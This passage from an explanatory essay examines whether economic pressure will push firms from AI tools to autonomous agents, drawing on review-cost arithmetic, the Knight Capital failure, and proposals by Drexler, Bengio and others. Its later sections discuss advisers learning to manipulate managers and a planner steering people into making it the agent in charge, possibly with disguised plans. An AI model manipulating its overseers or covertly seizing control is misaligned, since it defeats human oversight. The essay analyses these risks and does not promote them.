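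Jaeger and colleagues deny that machines have goals in a more biological sense. A living cell continually makes and repairs the parts that keep it going, and if it stops, it dies. Some things are therefore good or bad for the cell itself, whatever anybody else thinks. They argue that machines have only the purposes people give them. *Transforming Agency* (2024) applies a related standard to language models. To be an agent, a system must mark itself off as an individual, follow its own norms and be the source of its interaction with its surroundings. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. A language model doesn't produce or maintain itself, and its norms come from its developers and users.

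This may well be the right way to describe what is special about living things, and perhaps biologists should reserve the word "agent" for them. Jaeger would probably restrict the word this way, since the subtitle of his *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) says that artificial "agents" are not and won't be proper agents. A dispute over the word doesn't affect the fourth premise, because a system can meet the behavioural test for having a goal without being alive.

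Jaeger and colleagues do connect life with performance when they argue that true motivation can arise only from precariousness, so a system that can't die has nothing to keep it going. If that made a practical difference, agents with nothing at stake should slacken when a task becomes long or tedious. Some did in block-building experiments by Everitt and colleagues, but the shortfall varied a lot between models, though none of them was alive. Whatever the cause, developers can measure the shortfall and train models to reduce it.

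## Why an agent can be worth more than a tool

A machine that can plan can either carry out its plans or only show them to a person. The usual way of drawing this contrast comes from Karnofsky (2012), *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote that a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would most increase some measure, given the data they have. The tool then shows a person that action, its likely effects and the main alternatives, while the agent carries out the action.

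Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the driver the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. Some programs can work as either a tool or an agent. IBM's Watson gave its own answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could also list its best candidate answers with a score for each.

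Karnofsky pointed out that in nearly all modern software, programmers can replace the second step without changing the first. This is also true of language-model agents. He thought a very capable AI running as a tool could be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than the same AI running as an agent. But switching between the two versions takes so little work that a firm will tend to choose whichever is worth more to it.

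### The economic argument

The argument that firms will choose the agent runs as follows:

1. Much valuable work consists of pursuing a goal over time, through many actions that depend on how earlier ones turned out.
2. A system that acts saves the cost and delay of having a person approve or carry out each action.
3. Firms that save this cost and delay will take business from firms that don't.
4. So firms will pay for systems that act, as long as those systems are reliable enough.

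The writer Gwern Branwen made a well-known version of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that buyers want "to be at our destination without doing any driving", rather than good advice about routes. He expected people to prefer agents to tools unless the agents were considerably worse. Regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing at once could slow or stop the change, but he thought the pressure for it would always exist.

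The third premise holds better in some industries than others. A delivery firm whose agents rebook a missed parcel within seconds may well win customers from one whose staff do it the next morning. But a law firm's clients may be paying for a particular person to read every page.

Karnofsky had already addressed a version of this premise, that people would build agents to outrun their rivals. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and that the remedy was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He may be right, but he didn't deny that the incentive exists. He also accepted that a tool could gain autonomy in collecting data, as its developers stopped reviewing particular steps once they were confident that those steps worked. A firm that did the same with ordering stock or answering customers could end up with an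 agent without deciding to build one.

### Nine hours of work and one hour of review

Suppose a machine takes nine hours to do a job and a person then takes an hour to review the result. Review accounts for 10% of the total time. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, its part takes about five and a half minutes. The whole job then takes about 65 minutes, and review accounts for 92% of that. The job is only about nine times faster than before. Dropping the review would make it another twelve times faster.

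Computer scientists know this pattern as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ( (1 − p) + p/s )

Here p is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. With p = 0.9 and s = 100, the speed-up is 9.2, and it can never reach 10 however much faster the machine gets. The reviewer works as quickly and as well as before, but now causes almost all of the delay instead of a small part of it.

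The firm can solve part of the problem by hiring more reviewers. One reviewer handles eight jobs in an eight-hour day, while the machine could do 88, so the firm would need about eleven reviewers to use the machine's full capacity. It would then complete more jobs, but each customer would still wait more than an hour, and the firm would pay eleven salaries.

Delays add up quickly if a person has to approve every step. An agent that takes 50 steps of ten seconds each can finish in just over eight minutes. If somebody takes ten minutes to notice and approve each request, the same job takes about eight and a half hours.

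How much a delay for human review matters depends on the task. A quarterly report is worth about as much an hour later, so the firm may as well have somebody read it first. In share trading, a delay of one second can make an order worthless.

### When a reviewer is worth paying

A firm also has to consider what the review prevents. Leaving delay aside, reviewing a job pays for itself only if

cost of review < error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error

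Suppose a review costs $5, the system makes an error in 2% of jobs, the reviewer catches 80% of errors, and each error that gets through costs the firm $200. A review then saves 0.02 × 0.8 × $200 = $3.20 on average, less than its $5 cost, so the firm drops it. If an error costs $2,000 instead, a review saves $32 and the firm keeps it. But if the system then improves and makes errors in only 0.2% of jobs, the saving falls to $3.20 and the firm drops the review.

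So the more reliable a system becomes, the stronger the pressure to remove the person who checks it, even though that person may still be preventing a great deal of harm. At a million jobs a year, the improved system makes 2,000 errors, which cost $4 million. Reviewing every job would prevent $3.2 million of that loss but cost $5 million.

The calculation assumes that the firm gives its system the same work as before. But a firm that trusts its system more may give it bigger jobs. If the error rate falls to a tenth and the loss per error grows tenfold, a review is worth as much as before.

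It also assumes that the firm knows what errors cost, which is doubtful for rare disasters. Suppose the improved system also has a 1 in 100,000 chance on each job of causing a $10 million loss, and that reviewers would catch 80% of these errors too. The review would then save an average of another $80 per job, well above its $5 cost. But after 10,000 jobs, there is still a 90% chance that no such loss has occurred, so a firm that relies on its own records will probably drop a review it should keep.

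The firm may also ignore losses that fall on other people. If an error does $2,000 of damage but the firm bears only $200 of it, then at an error rate of 2% a review saves society $32 and the firm $3.20. The law can correct this by making the firm pay for the whole loss. But as Hadfield and Koh point out in their survey, few legal systems hold people liable for harm they could not have foreseen or avoided. This gap is serious when the owner's only instruction to the agent was to make a million dollars.

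Review is also less valuable than the formula suggests because reviewers make mistakes. Suppose the reviewer spoils 1% of the good results, and each error, whether missed or introduced, loses the firm $200. If 2% of results start out wrong, review prevents an average of $3.20 in losses per result and causes $1.96. If only 0.2% start out wrong, it prevents 32 cents and causes about $2, so the firm would be better off without review even if it were free.

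Branwen saw this happen in advanced chess, where people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to programs and chose between the moves the programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click. He also argues that people who supervise a good system lose their skills, like drivers who follow a satnav, and so become less able to notice when it goes wrong.

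Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong (2025) in which several people or systems handle a decision in turn, each with some chance of correcting an existing error and some chance of introducing a new one. In simple yes-or-no decisions, those with the highest ratio of the first chance to the second should go last. Hadfield and Koh think this probably means people should decide last for now, but they don't consider that inevitable. They cite a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in which leaving the work entirely to AI gave better results than combining AI with people. The experiment shows that adding a person doesn't always help, though one study of fact-checking can't settle the matter for management or medicine.

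Firms can also review only some of an agent's work. Checking one job in twenty cuts the average review cost from $5 to 25 cents per job, and may be enough to reveal that the system has started making a new kind of error. A firm could also let an agent spend up to $500 without approval and have a person approve anything larger. These compromises keep much of the speed, so the economic argument supports a large increase in autonomy better than it supports removing people altogether.

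### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Trading firms removed people from individual share-trading decisions long before language models existed. Branwen uses high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, to illustrate Amdahl's law. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading decision, speeding up the program can at most double the overall speed, and rivals without that person would always trade first.

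On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital showed how badly this could go. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's SMARS program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't retest Power Peg.

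In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran SMARS. A technician forgot to copy it to the eighth, and nobody checked. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server responded to the setting by starting Power Peg, which could no longer detect when to stop.

While handling 212 customer orders, the server sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes and made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

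The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Its shares lost three quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013), and a rival, Getco, helped rescue the firm and later merged with it. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

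SMARS was hardly an agent, since it went on buying and selling long after it had filled its customers' orders. But the case shows what can happen when a program acts faster than people can follow. Senior staff at Knight noticed large positions building up as soon as the market opened, but their monitoring program sent no alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, another system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

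Approving every order by hand would have been impractical, since 4 million approvals at five seconds each would take one person more than 5,500 hours. But the SEC found that Knight also lacked much cheaper safeguards. It did not require a second technician to check new code on SMARS, and it had no program that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders coming in. Neither safeguard would have slowed trading much. Even if only 1 in 100,000 installations of new code led to such a loss, a check that prevented 80% of these losses would be worth about $3,700 per installation, far more than an hour of a technician's work costs.

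Knight's experience therefore supports removing people from routine actions, but not from the rare steps where one mistake can be repeated millions of times. The SEC (2013) took a similar view in its settlement, which required Knight to pay a $12 million penalty and hire a consultant to review its controls, but not to put people back in charge of each order. The case also shows that self-interest isn't always enough to make a firm protect itself. Knight stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars and still hadn't taken these precautions, presumably because nobody there had imagined this particular failure.

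### Who gains from autonomy

The calculations so far concern a single firm. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models a whole economy to compare AI that can work on its own with AI that can only advise. In the model, workers face problems of varying difficulty and produce one unit of output for each problem they solve. A person's knowledge is the share of problems they can solve alone. Workers who are stuck can ask someone more knowledgeable, which takes some of that person's time.

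For example, suppose answering a question takes half as long as working on a problem. An expert who can solve 90% of problems then has time to help four workers who can each solve 50%. Together they produce 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 units. If all five worked alone, they would produce 4 × 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.9.

Now suppose that AI systems arrive that can solve 50% of problems, and that there is more than enough computing power to run them. What happens next depends on whether they are autonomous:

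- If they are, each can produce 0.5 units alone, so renting one costs 0.5. The expert can rent four of them as workers for 2 units, produce 3.6 and keep 1.6, compared with 0.9 for working alone. A beginner who can solve only 20% of problems can ask an AI for help with the other 80%. This raises the beginner's output to 0.5, but the AI's time costs 0.2, leaving 0.3.
- If the AI systems can only advise, there aren't enough people to keep them all busy, so the price of using one falls to zero. The beginner gets the same help for nothing and keeps the full 0.5. The expert can no longer use AI systems as workers.

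Ide and Talamàs prove that these differences hold more generally. The most knowledgeable people do better with autonomous AI, while the least knowledgeable do better with AI that only advises. Unless autonomous AI is good enough, it can even leave the least knowledgeable worse off than they would be with no AI. Total output is always higher with autonomous AI, because some computing power sits idle when AI can only advise. A government that required AI to remain an adviser would therefore give up some output for more equality.

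The model also helps explain who would push for autonomy. In the example, the owners of computing power earn 0.5 per AI system if it can work alone and nothing if it can't. In reality, computing power is scarcer than the model assumes, so AI advice isn't free, but developers would still have a strong interest in selling systems that can do whole jobs.

However, the result about output depends heavily on the model's assumption that AI systems do no damage when they fail. A system that can't solve a problem produces nothing, but it can't, for example, lose $460 million in 45 minutes. If unused machines can work alone and do no harm, letting them work is bound to raise output. The model shows how large the benefits of autonomy could be and how people would share them, but not whether they outweigh the damage from mistakes.

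### The cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put that cost at the centre of their model. They compare what it costs to have a machine do a task with what it costs to have a person verify the result. Computing power drives down the first cost. The second is

cost to verify = w × t / S

where w is the wage of an expert, t is how long it takes for the true outcome to become clear, and S is the expert's experience. A programmer finds out in an instant whether code compiles, but an investor may need years to find out whether backing a new company was a good decision. Suppose w is 100 and S is 10. A task with t = 1 costs 10 to verify, and one with t = 50 costs 500. If the firm is willing to pay up to 200 for verification, it will check the first task but not the second.

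Catalini and colleagues use the term "runaway risk zone" for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Firms still have good reason to automate these tasks, because they receive the savings while other people bear part of the risk. As computing power gets cheaper, more tasks enter the zone. Catalini and colleagues also use verification costs to explain why the first popular AI products were chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code, all of which a user can check within seconds.

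They add that automation may make verification more expensive over time, because people gain the experience they need to check work by doing that work themselves. In the simplest version of their model, experience settles at the share of time people spend on routine work and practice, divided by the rate at which they lose experience. Suppose people spend 40% of their time on routine work and 10% on simulated practice, and lose 10% of their experience a year. Their experience settles at 0.5/0.1 = 5. If machines take over three quarters of the routine work, their experience falls to 0.2/0.1 = 2, and verification becomes two and a half times as expensive. More practice in simulations would help prevent this.

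Firms could try to save money by having one AI system check another. If each misses 10% of errors and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. But if they share the same blind spots, the second catches nothing new and 10% still get through. Catalini and colleagues expect shared blind spots to give firms false confidence. Hadfield and Koh have the same worry on a larger scale, because copies of one agent in many firms may all make the same mistake at once. They mention the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when shares briefly lost about $1 trillion in value and automated trading probably made the fall worse.

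The gloomy trend in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* follows largely from its assumptions. In the equation above, more computing power doesn't make verification cheaper, but in reality it often does, as when a program tests code or checks a mathematical proof. Catalini and colleagues accept that better monitoring tools could reduce the cost and recommend investing in them. Their model is more convincing for decisions whose results take years to appear, such as a change of strategy, because running more tests today can't reveal the outcome. A good planner would also be most valuable for these decisions.

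### Planning as a way to better answers

Branwen's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its actions can choose what to learn, which data to look at and how long to think. This argument doesn't depend on agents saving anyone time.

For example, suppose a bug appeared in one of 1,000 successive versions of a program and has been in every version since. A tester who has to choose all the tests in advance must test nearly every version to be sure of finding where the bug started. A tester who can choose each test after seeing the last result can start in the middle and halve the range each time, which takes ten tests. Branwen cites similar gains in statistics, where trials that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often need a fraction of the usual number of participants. He finds the same principle in neural networks, many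 of which learn to concentrate their computation on the most relevant parts of their input.

He also argues that an agent can never be worse than a tool, since it can always choose to just give advice. This assumes that the agent has learned when to hold back, which a cautious buyer would doubt.

Choosing what to compute is also very different from spending a firm's money. A system that can run searches and tests gets much of the benefit Branwen describes, even if a person still has to approve every payment. Karnofsky allowed his tools a fixed set of safe actions for collecting data. Branwen's second argument is therefore a better reason to expect systems that plan than to expect systems that act without approval. The distinction is harder to maintain when a system can only get information by acting. To learn what customers will pay, for instance, it has to try different prices on them.

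Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect strong incentives to build systems that plan and understand their strategic situation:

- Planning is useful. Selling a product or running an experiment involves choosing actions for their results, often in situations where trial and error would be too expensive.
- It may be the cheapest route with the techniques available. Developers lack training data for many tasks, so the most efficient approach may be to train a general planner and then adapt it to each task.
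- It may arise as a by-product. A system trained hard enough on something else, such as predicting text, may develop planning because planning helps, whether or not its developers want it to.

Carlsmith puts most weight on the first reason, and says it would be a substantial comfort to learn that such systems aren't especially useful. Since he wrote, the third reason has gained some support from the finding that a language model picked a rhyme before composing the line that led to it. But planning a line of verse is very different from planning a business. Neither the second nor the third reason implies that a firm would let the system act unsupervised.

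He estimated an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build such systems if they were feasible. He put the chance that they would be feasible by 2070 at 65%, which makes the chance of both 52%. The claim that economic incentives favour building systems that plan and pursue goals is less demanding than his, because a machine can do valuable work in pursuit of a goal without understanding how power would help it. His 80% is therefore, if anything, a low estimate for that claim.

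Most of the remaining 20% reflects Carlsmith's doubt that tasks which seem to require planning actually require it. People have often assumed that a machine will need the same abilities humans use for a task, and he thinks their record is quite poor. He also notes that a firm could divide planning among several systems. To automate a chief executive's long-term strategy, one system might propose plans, a second predict their effect on earnings, a third predict whether a panel of people would judge them legal and ethical, and a fourth break the chosen plan into tasks. No single system would be trying to maximise the company's earnings, but together they would behave like a planner with that goal. A firm could also have people do some of the parts to check the rest, at least until their slowness became too expensive.

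## The case that tools and bounded services are enough

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives a fuller version of Carlsmith's suggestion that several systems could share a planner's work. Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that AI could come to do every task people want done without any single system holding a broad, lasting goal. If he is right, a firm could automate most of its work without an artificial manager.

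### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler calls his model comprehensive AI services. According to *AI Services (CAIS)*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, an AI service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translation is one of Drexler's examples. A program may need to know a great deal about the world to translate a contract well, but it only has to translate that contract and then stop.

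New abilities come from services that develop other services. Suppose a firm needs to check Portuguese customs forms and no existing program can do it. A development service could collect examples, train a new system and test it. Together, the services could eventually cover every task, though each would do only its own. Some of them could be agents. "In this picture agents are not central, they are products," Drexler said in a talk at the EA Global conference (2018).

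Drexler can therefore accept the first premise of the economic argument, that much valuable work consists of pursuing a goal over time, but he denies that one system has to hold the goal. Companies already work this way to some extent, since a firm can pursue profit for decades through clerks who each do a limited job.

Drexler also limits the premises about delay and competition to tactical decisions, such as steering a car. There, waiting for a person can ruin the result, so competition favours letting the system act alone. In strategic decisions, quality matters more than a few hours' delay, and a system that could make an excellent decision could just as well suggest several excellent options. He expects senior people to keep the choice among those options for themselves.

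A system that only advises could still manipulate people. Suppose training scores an adviser by the firm's profit after each recommendation. A plan the manager rejects earns nothing, so training favours persuasive plans as well as good ones. Drexler proposes scoring the adviser instead on how well it predicts what happens if the manager takes a given option. A forecast that a new supplier would save $50,000 then scores well if firms that switch save about that much, however many of them switch. He concedes that competition may still favour systems that produce "perversely appealing messages".

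One reply to Drexler is that dividing up the work has drawbacks, as Cotra accepts for long software projects. Another is that developers have since focused on general models, and one language model now translates, writes code and answers customers' questions. The shift to general models weakens Drexler's picture of many separate systems more than his idea of bounded work. Software can still give the same model a different task each time, with a budget and a stopping point, and each run fits the definition of a service.

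However, those bounds are easy to loosen. A firm that likes what its agent does in an hour can let it run for a week, and a firm that connects its services in a permanent loop may get a goal-directed system that nobody designed. Drexler denies that a system of services is equivalent to a single agent, but he says that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need more study. His model shows that firms could automate a great deal without building a system that has broad goals, but it does not show that they would continue to avoid building one.

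### A predictor with no stake in the answer

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, wants to separate intelligence from goals more strictly. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a system they call Scientist AI. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent but would have very little ability to affect the world and no goals. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025 to build it. LawZero works on the principle that a system can understand the world to any depth without having preferences about how it turns out.

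The design combines a world model, which proposes theories that might explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. Each theory's weight is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data if the theory is true. Simpler theories have higher prior probabilities.

Suppose a factory's supplier has delivered late three times in a row, and the factory's owner asks how likely the supplier is to go bankrupt this year. To keep the example short, we consider only two theories.

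1. The first theory is that the supplier has had bad luck. The second, that it is running out of money, takes two more bits to state. If each bit halves the prior, the first theory starts out four times as likely, at 80% to 20%.
2. Bad luck would produce three late deliveries 10% of the time, and money trouble 60% of the time. The weights are therefore 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which makes the probabilities 40% and 60%.
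3. The chance of bankruptcy is 5% on the first theory and 50% on the second. The answer is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 50% = 32%.

A conventionally trained network might settle on one theory and give that theory's answer, 5% or 50%, with too much confidence. Real questions have too many possible theories to list, so the inference machine would be a neural network that approximates the average of their answers.

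In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain how they hope to stop the predictor from acquiring goals. First, the training data would separate claims from facts. If the supplier's chief executive says that the company is sound, the data would record that the executive said so, and the predictor would estimate separately whether the company is sound. They want the predictor to explain what people write, including boasts and threats, without learning to imitate it.

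Second, training would never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. A published forecast of bankruptcy could scare off the supplier's other customers and so come true. If developers kept whichever version made the most accurate forecasts after release, they could end up selecting one that brings about what it forecasts. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train only on a fixed dataset. The consequences of a forecast could enter the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

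Ordinary code would handle any searches or other actions. Before releasing an answer or taking an action, this code would use the predictor to estimate how much doing so would raise the risk of harm, and would block the answer or action if the increase was above a set limit.

The 2026 paper also gives a mathematical bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

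Bengio and colleagues define R by grouping all possible predictors according to how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. These arguments are about a design, and nobody has measured either number in a working system.

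The bound covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents that people build around the predictor. So far, the step that sorts text into claims and facts exists only as a list of requirements.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the paper as a foundation and proposes experiments to test its assumptions. LawZero had about 30 employees in February 2026, and *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) describes it as a humble organisation with an ambitious aim. Scientist AI is still a research programme, and firms can't buy it instead of an agent.

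If the predictor works, it would weaken the first premise of the economic argument, because some work that seems to require pursuing a goal would require only good predictions. For example, a laboratory could choose its next experiment by using the predictor to estimate which one would be most informative. Bengio and colleagues also want the predictor to check the actions of other companies' agents and to help researchers design safer AI.

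But Bengio and colleagues describe how easily a user could turn their proposed system into an agent. The user would repeatedly ask what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer and feed back the result. Today's language-model agents run on essentially the same loop. Bengio and colleagues also write that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems, and that only global coordination can solve the problem. LawZero itself is now working on agentic extensions. Firms might therefore get systems that act without hidden goals, but Bengio's proposal gives little reason to think that they will give up systems that act.

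### Supervision as good business

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect firms to keep control of AI for commercial reasons. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that poorly controlled systems make too many mistakes to be worth using for important work. They therefore dispute the premise that a firm saves money by removing human oversight. They expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them.

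People can supervise AI systems without approving every action. In passages quoted in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor mention audits before and during use, and monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong. They also want systems to have no more access than their task requires.

Part of their evidence comes from about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance claims. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. One reason for caution is that newer systems can fail in ways their tests don't reveal. The health software company Epic sold a tool for detecting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

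AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replies that the least cautious users determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one study 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. This is good evidence against slow adoption, but it does little to show that AI is working without supervision, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to look for problems in a treatment plan is using it as an adviser and still treats the patient.

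A better reply is that checking every job costs more than it saves once a system makes few enough errors. The AI Futures Project adds that control works best while AI is close to human ability, and doubts that it would restrain a much more capable system that was working against its supervisors.

A firm needs to know how reliable its system is before it can tell when to stop checking it. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, point out that the industry has no good way to measure reliability, or even a good definition of it. A careful firm should therefore keep its supervisors, though a careless one could dismiss them without seeing any figures on the risk.

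Early experience gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. People who leave agents running overnight like the idea of waking up to finished work, but Fortune (2026) reports that early users find this autonomy fragile, unpredictable and a lot of work to manage. People may also continue to supervise agents but do so ineffectively. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) warns that the usual methods of human oversight are strained when agents turn a broad request into a plan and carry it out across many programs.

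In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan still defend their view, citing AI's slow effect on jobs. They disagree less than it seems with the economic argument, which is only that firms will pay for systems that are reliable enough. Audits and spending limits also leave a system free to act most of the time. Kapoor and Narayanan's case against firms deploying agents without controls is good, and stronger than their case against agents in general.

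### "Should not" and "will not"

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, object to autonomy on ethical grounds. They distinguish five levels by how much control people give up:

- The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
- The model chooses between paths that a person has written.
- The model chooses which tool to use and with what settings.
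- The model decides which steps to take and when to stop.
- The model writes new code and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow with each level of autonomy. Errors build up from step to step, and an outsider who hijacks an agent can do more damage when it has more freedom. They oppose systems that can write and run code beyond limits set in advance, and consider semi-autonomous systems a better balance of benefit and risk.

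Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion that nobody should build these agents is compatible with every premise of the economic argument, because firms may build them anyway. People rarely campaign against products that nobody wants to make. Mitchell and colleagues also accept that agents become more helpful as they need less guidance, and buyers would pay for that. Their argument could change what firms do if it led to laws or persuaded customers, but whether it will is a separate prediction about politics.

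Opponents of full autonomy object to different things. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines a fully autonomous system as one that can develop its own objectives. A ban on such systems would still allow a coding agent that writes and runs new programs but pursues only the objective its user set, while a ban on systems that write and run their own code might not. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a ban need not make systems less capable.

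### Where the goal has to be

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked in 2019 why people would build goal-directed machines at all. People want help achieving their goals, but Shah pointed out that this only requires the person and the machine together to pursue a goal. A buyer using a program that forecasts demand already does this. If sales fall, the forecast changes and the buyer orders less, though the program itself isn't trying to achieve anything.

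The person's share of the goal pursuit depends on whether the person or the machine makes better decisions. Shah thought it would probably be best to leave most or all decisions to a far more intelligent machine, which would then look goal-directed by itself. He also suggested an intermediate arrangement in which a person decides each day what the system should do, and the system plans only for that day.

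He considered several other reasons:

- Pursuing a goal can lead to methods nobody has thought of. In 2016 AlphaGo surprised professional Go players with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. Shah found this a good argument, but wanted to look for safer ways to get the same benefit.
- Reinforcement learning seems designed to produce goal-directed agents. Shah replied that the agents of the time mostly repeated what had worked before, and that training a chief executive by trial and error would require many complete attempts at running a company.
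- Humans are intelligent and pursue goals, so intelligent machines may do so too. Shah gave this little weight because it is close to a sample of one.

Part of his second reply is now out of date, because language-model agents handle many tasks that weren't in their training. Developers still can't collect thousands of complete attempts at running a company. Shah concluded that people would build goal-directed systems by default, since it is easy to state what we want as a goal, but he thought researchers might offer them something better.

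He also argued that a system could act without being goal-directed. A program trained to imitate a human buyer would place orders, but only because the buyer would have placed them. Critics replied that if a strike closed a port, the program would have to work out which orders now served the buyer's goal, and would then be pursuing that goal itself. They are right if goal pursuit is judged by behaviour, but a system that adopts its user's new goal is much easier to manage than one that keeps pursuing the old one.

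### The plan to put the planner in charge

Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Drexler, argued that even a machine that only makes plans would tend towards agency:

1. Somebody asks the machine for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available.
2. One of those resources is the machine itself, which may be better at this kind of work than anyone else.
3. The best plan will therefore often be to turn the machine into an agent with that goal.
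4. The more capable the machine is, the better this plan becomes.

The plan might not say so openly, but it could lead people to consult the machine so often, and follow its advice so faithfully, that the machine would practically be in charge.

If an agent has to act, a machine could devise a plan for making itself an agent without already being one, though one reply holds that it must be. A consultant can conclude that a client's best option is to hire the consultant, put that in the report and leave the client to decide. A planning program could likewise recommend that it be made an agent, and the user could refuse or ask only for plans that people carry out.

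The reply works better against the version in which the machine hides its real plan. To do that, the machine would have to choose its words for their effect on the reader, in order to bring about an outcome. That is pursuing a goal, and Armstrong would have to explain where the goal came from. Nothing in a search for efficient plans favours a disguised plan over an open one that works better. Training that rewards advice for its results could favour disguised plans, which is why Drexler and Bengio both want to avoid such training.

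The open version adds little to the economic argument, because firms can see for themselves that letting a good planner act would save time. Handing over control is the best plan only if the likely harm from mistakes is small enough.

### What a purchasing department would pay for

Critics and defenders of the economic argument often mean different things by "agent". Buyers might want systems that act, systems that act over long horizons, or systems with broad goals of their own, and wanting one kind doesn't always mean wanting the others. For example, a bicycle factory that places 40,000 orders a year for parts might want a system that can place them, but not one with broad goals of its own.

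A program at a factory suggests each order, and a buyer spends three minutes approving it. The approvals take 2,000 hours a year and cost $80,000 at $40 an hour. The factory then lets the program place routine orders itself and sends only the largest 1% to a person, who spends half an hour on each. Human review now takes 200 hours a year and costs $8,000. As long as the program's extra mistakes cost less than the $72,000 saved, the factory has a good reason to buy a system that acts on its own.

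Planning further ahead is also worth money. Suppose the factory needs 50,000 gear sets a year. One supplier charges $100 a set and another charges $104, but the second will stop making them unless the factory buys 10,000 a year. A program that judges each order separately always picks the cheaper supplier. Keeping the second one in business costs 10,000 × $4 = $40,000 a year. If there is a 10% chance each year that the first supplier fails, and having no replacement would cost $1 million, keeping the second supplier prevents an average loss of $100,000 a year. A system that plans ahead would therefore save the factory an average of $60,000 a year.

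This is a weaker reason to let the system decide alone. If a manager spends ten hours a quarter reviewing the plan, at $60 an hour, the review costs $2,400 a year. It pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a million-dollar mistake by about a quarter of a percentage point. A delay of a few days hardly matters either. So the factory may well automate the orders and leave the final say on strategy to a person, as Drexler expects. That could change if suppliers' agents began making offers that expired within minutes.

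*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that longer tasks require more initiative. The task involving the gear sets does require it, because the system has to notice the danger before anyone asks about it. But the system needs initiative only to find ways to keep the factory supplied, not to choose what the factory is for.

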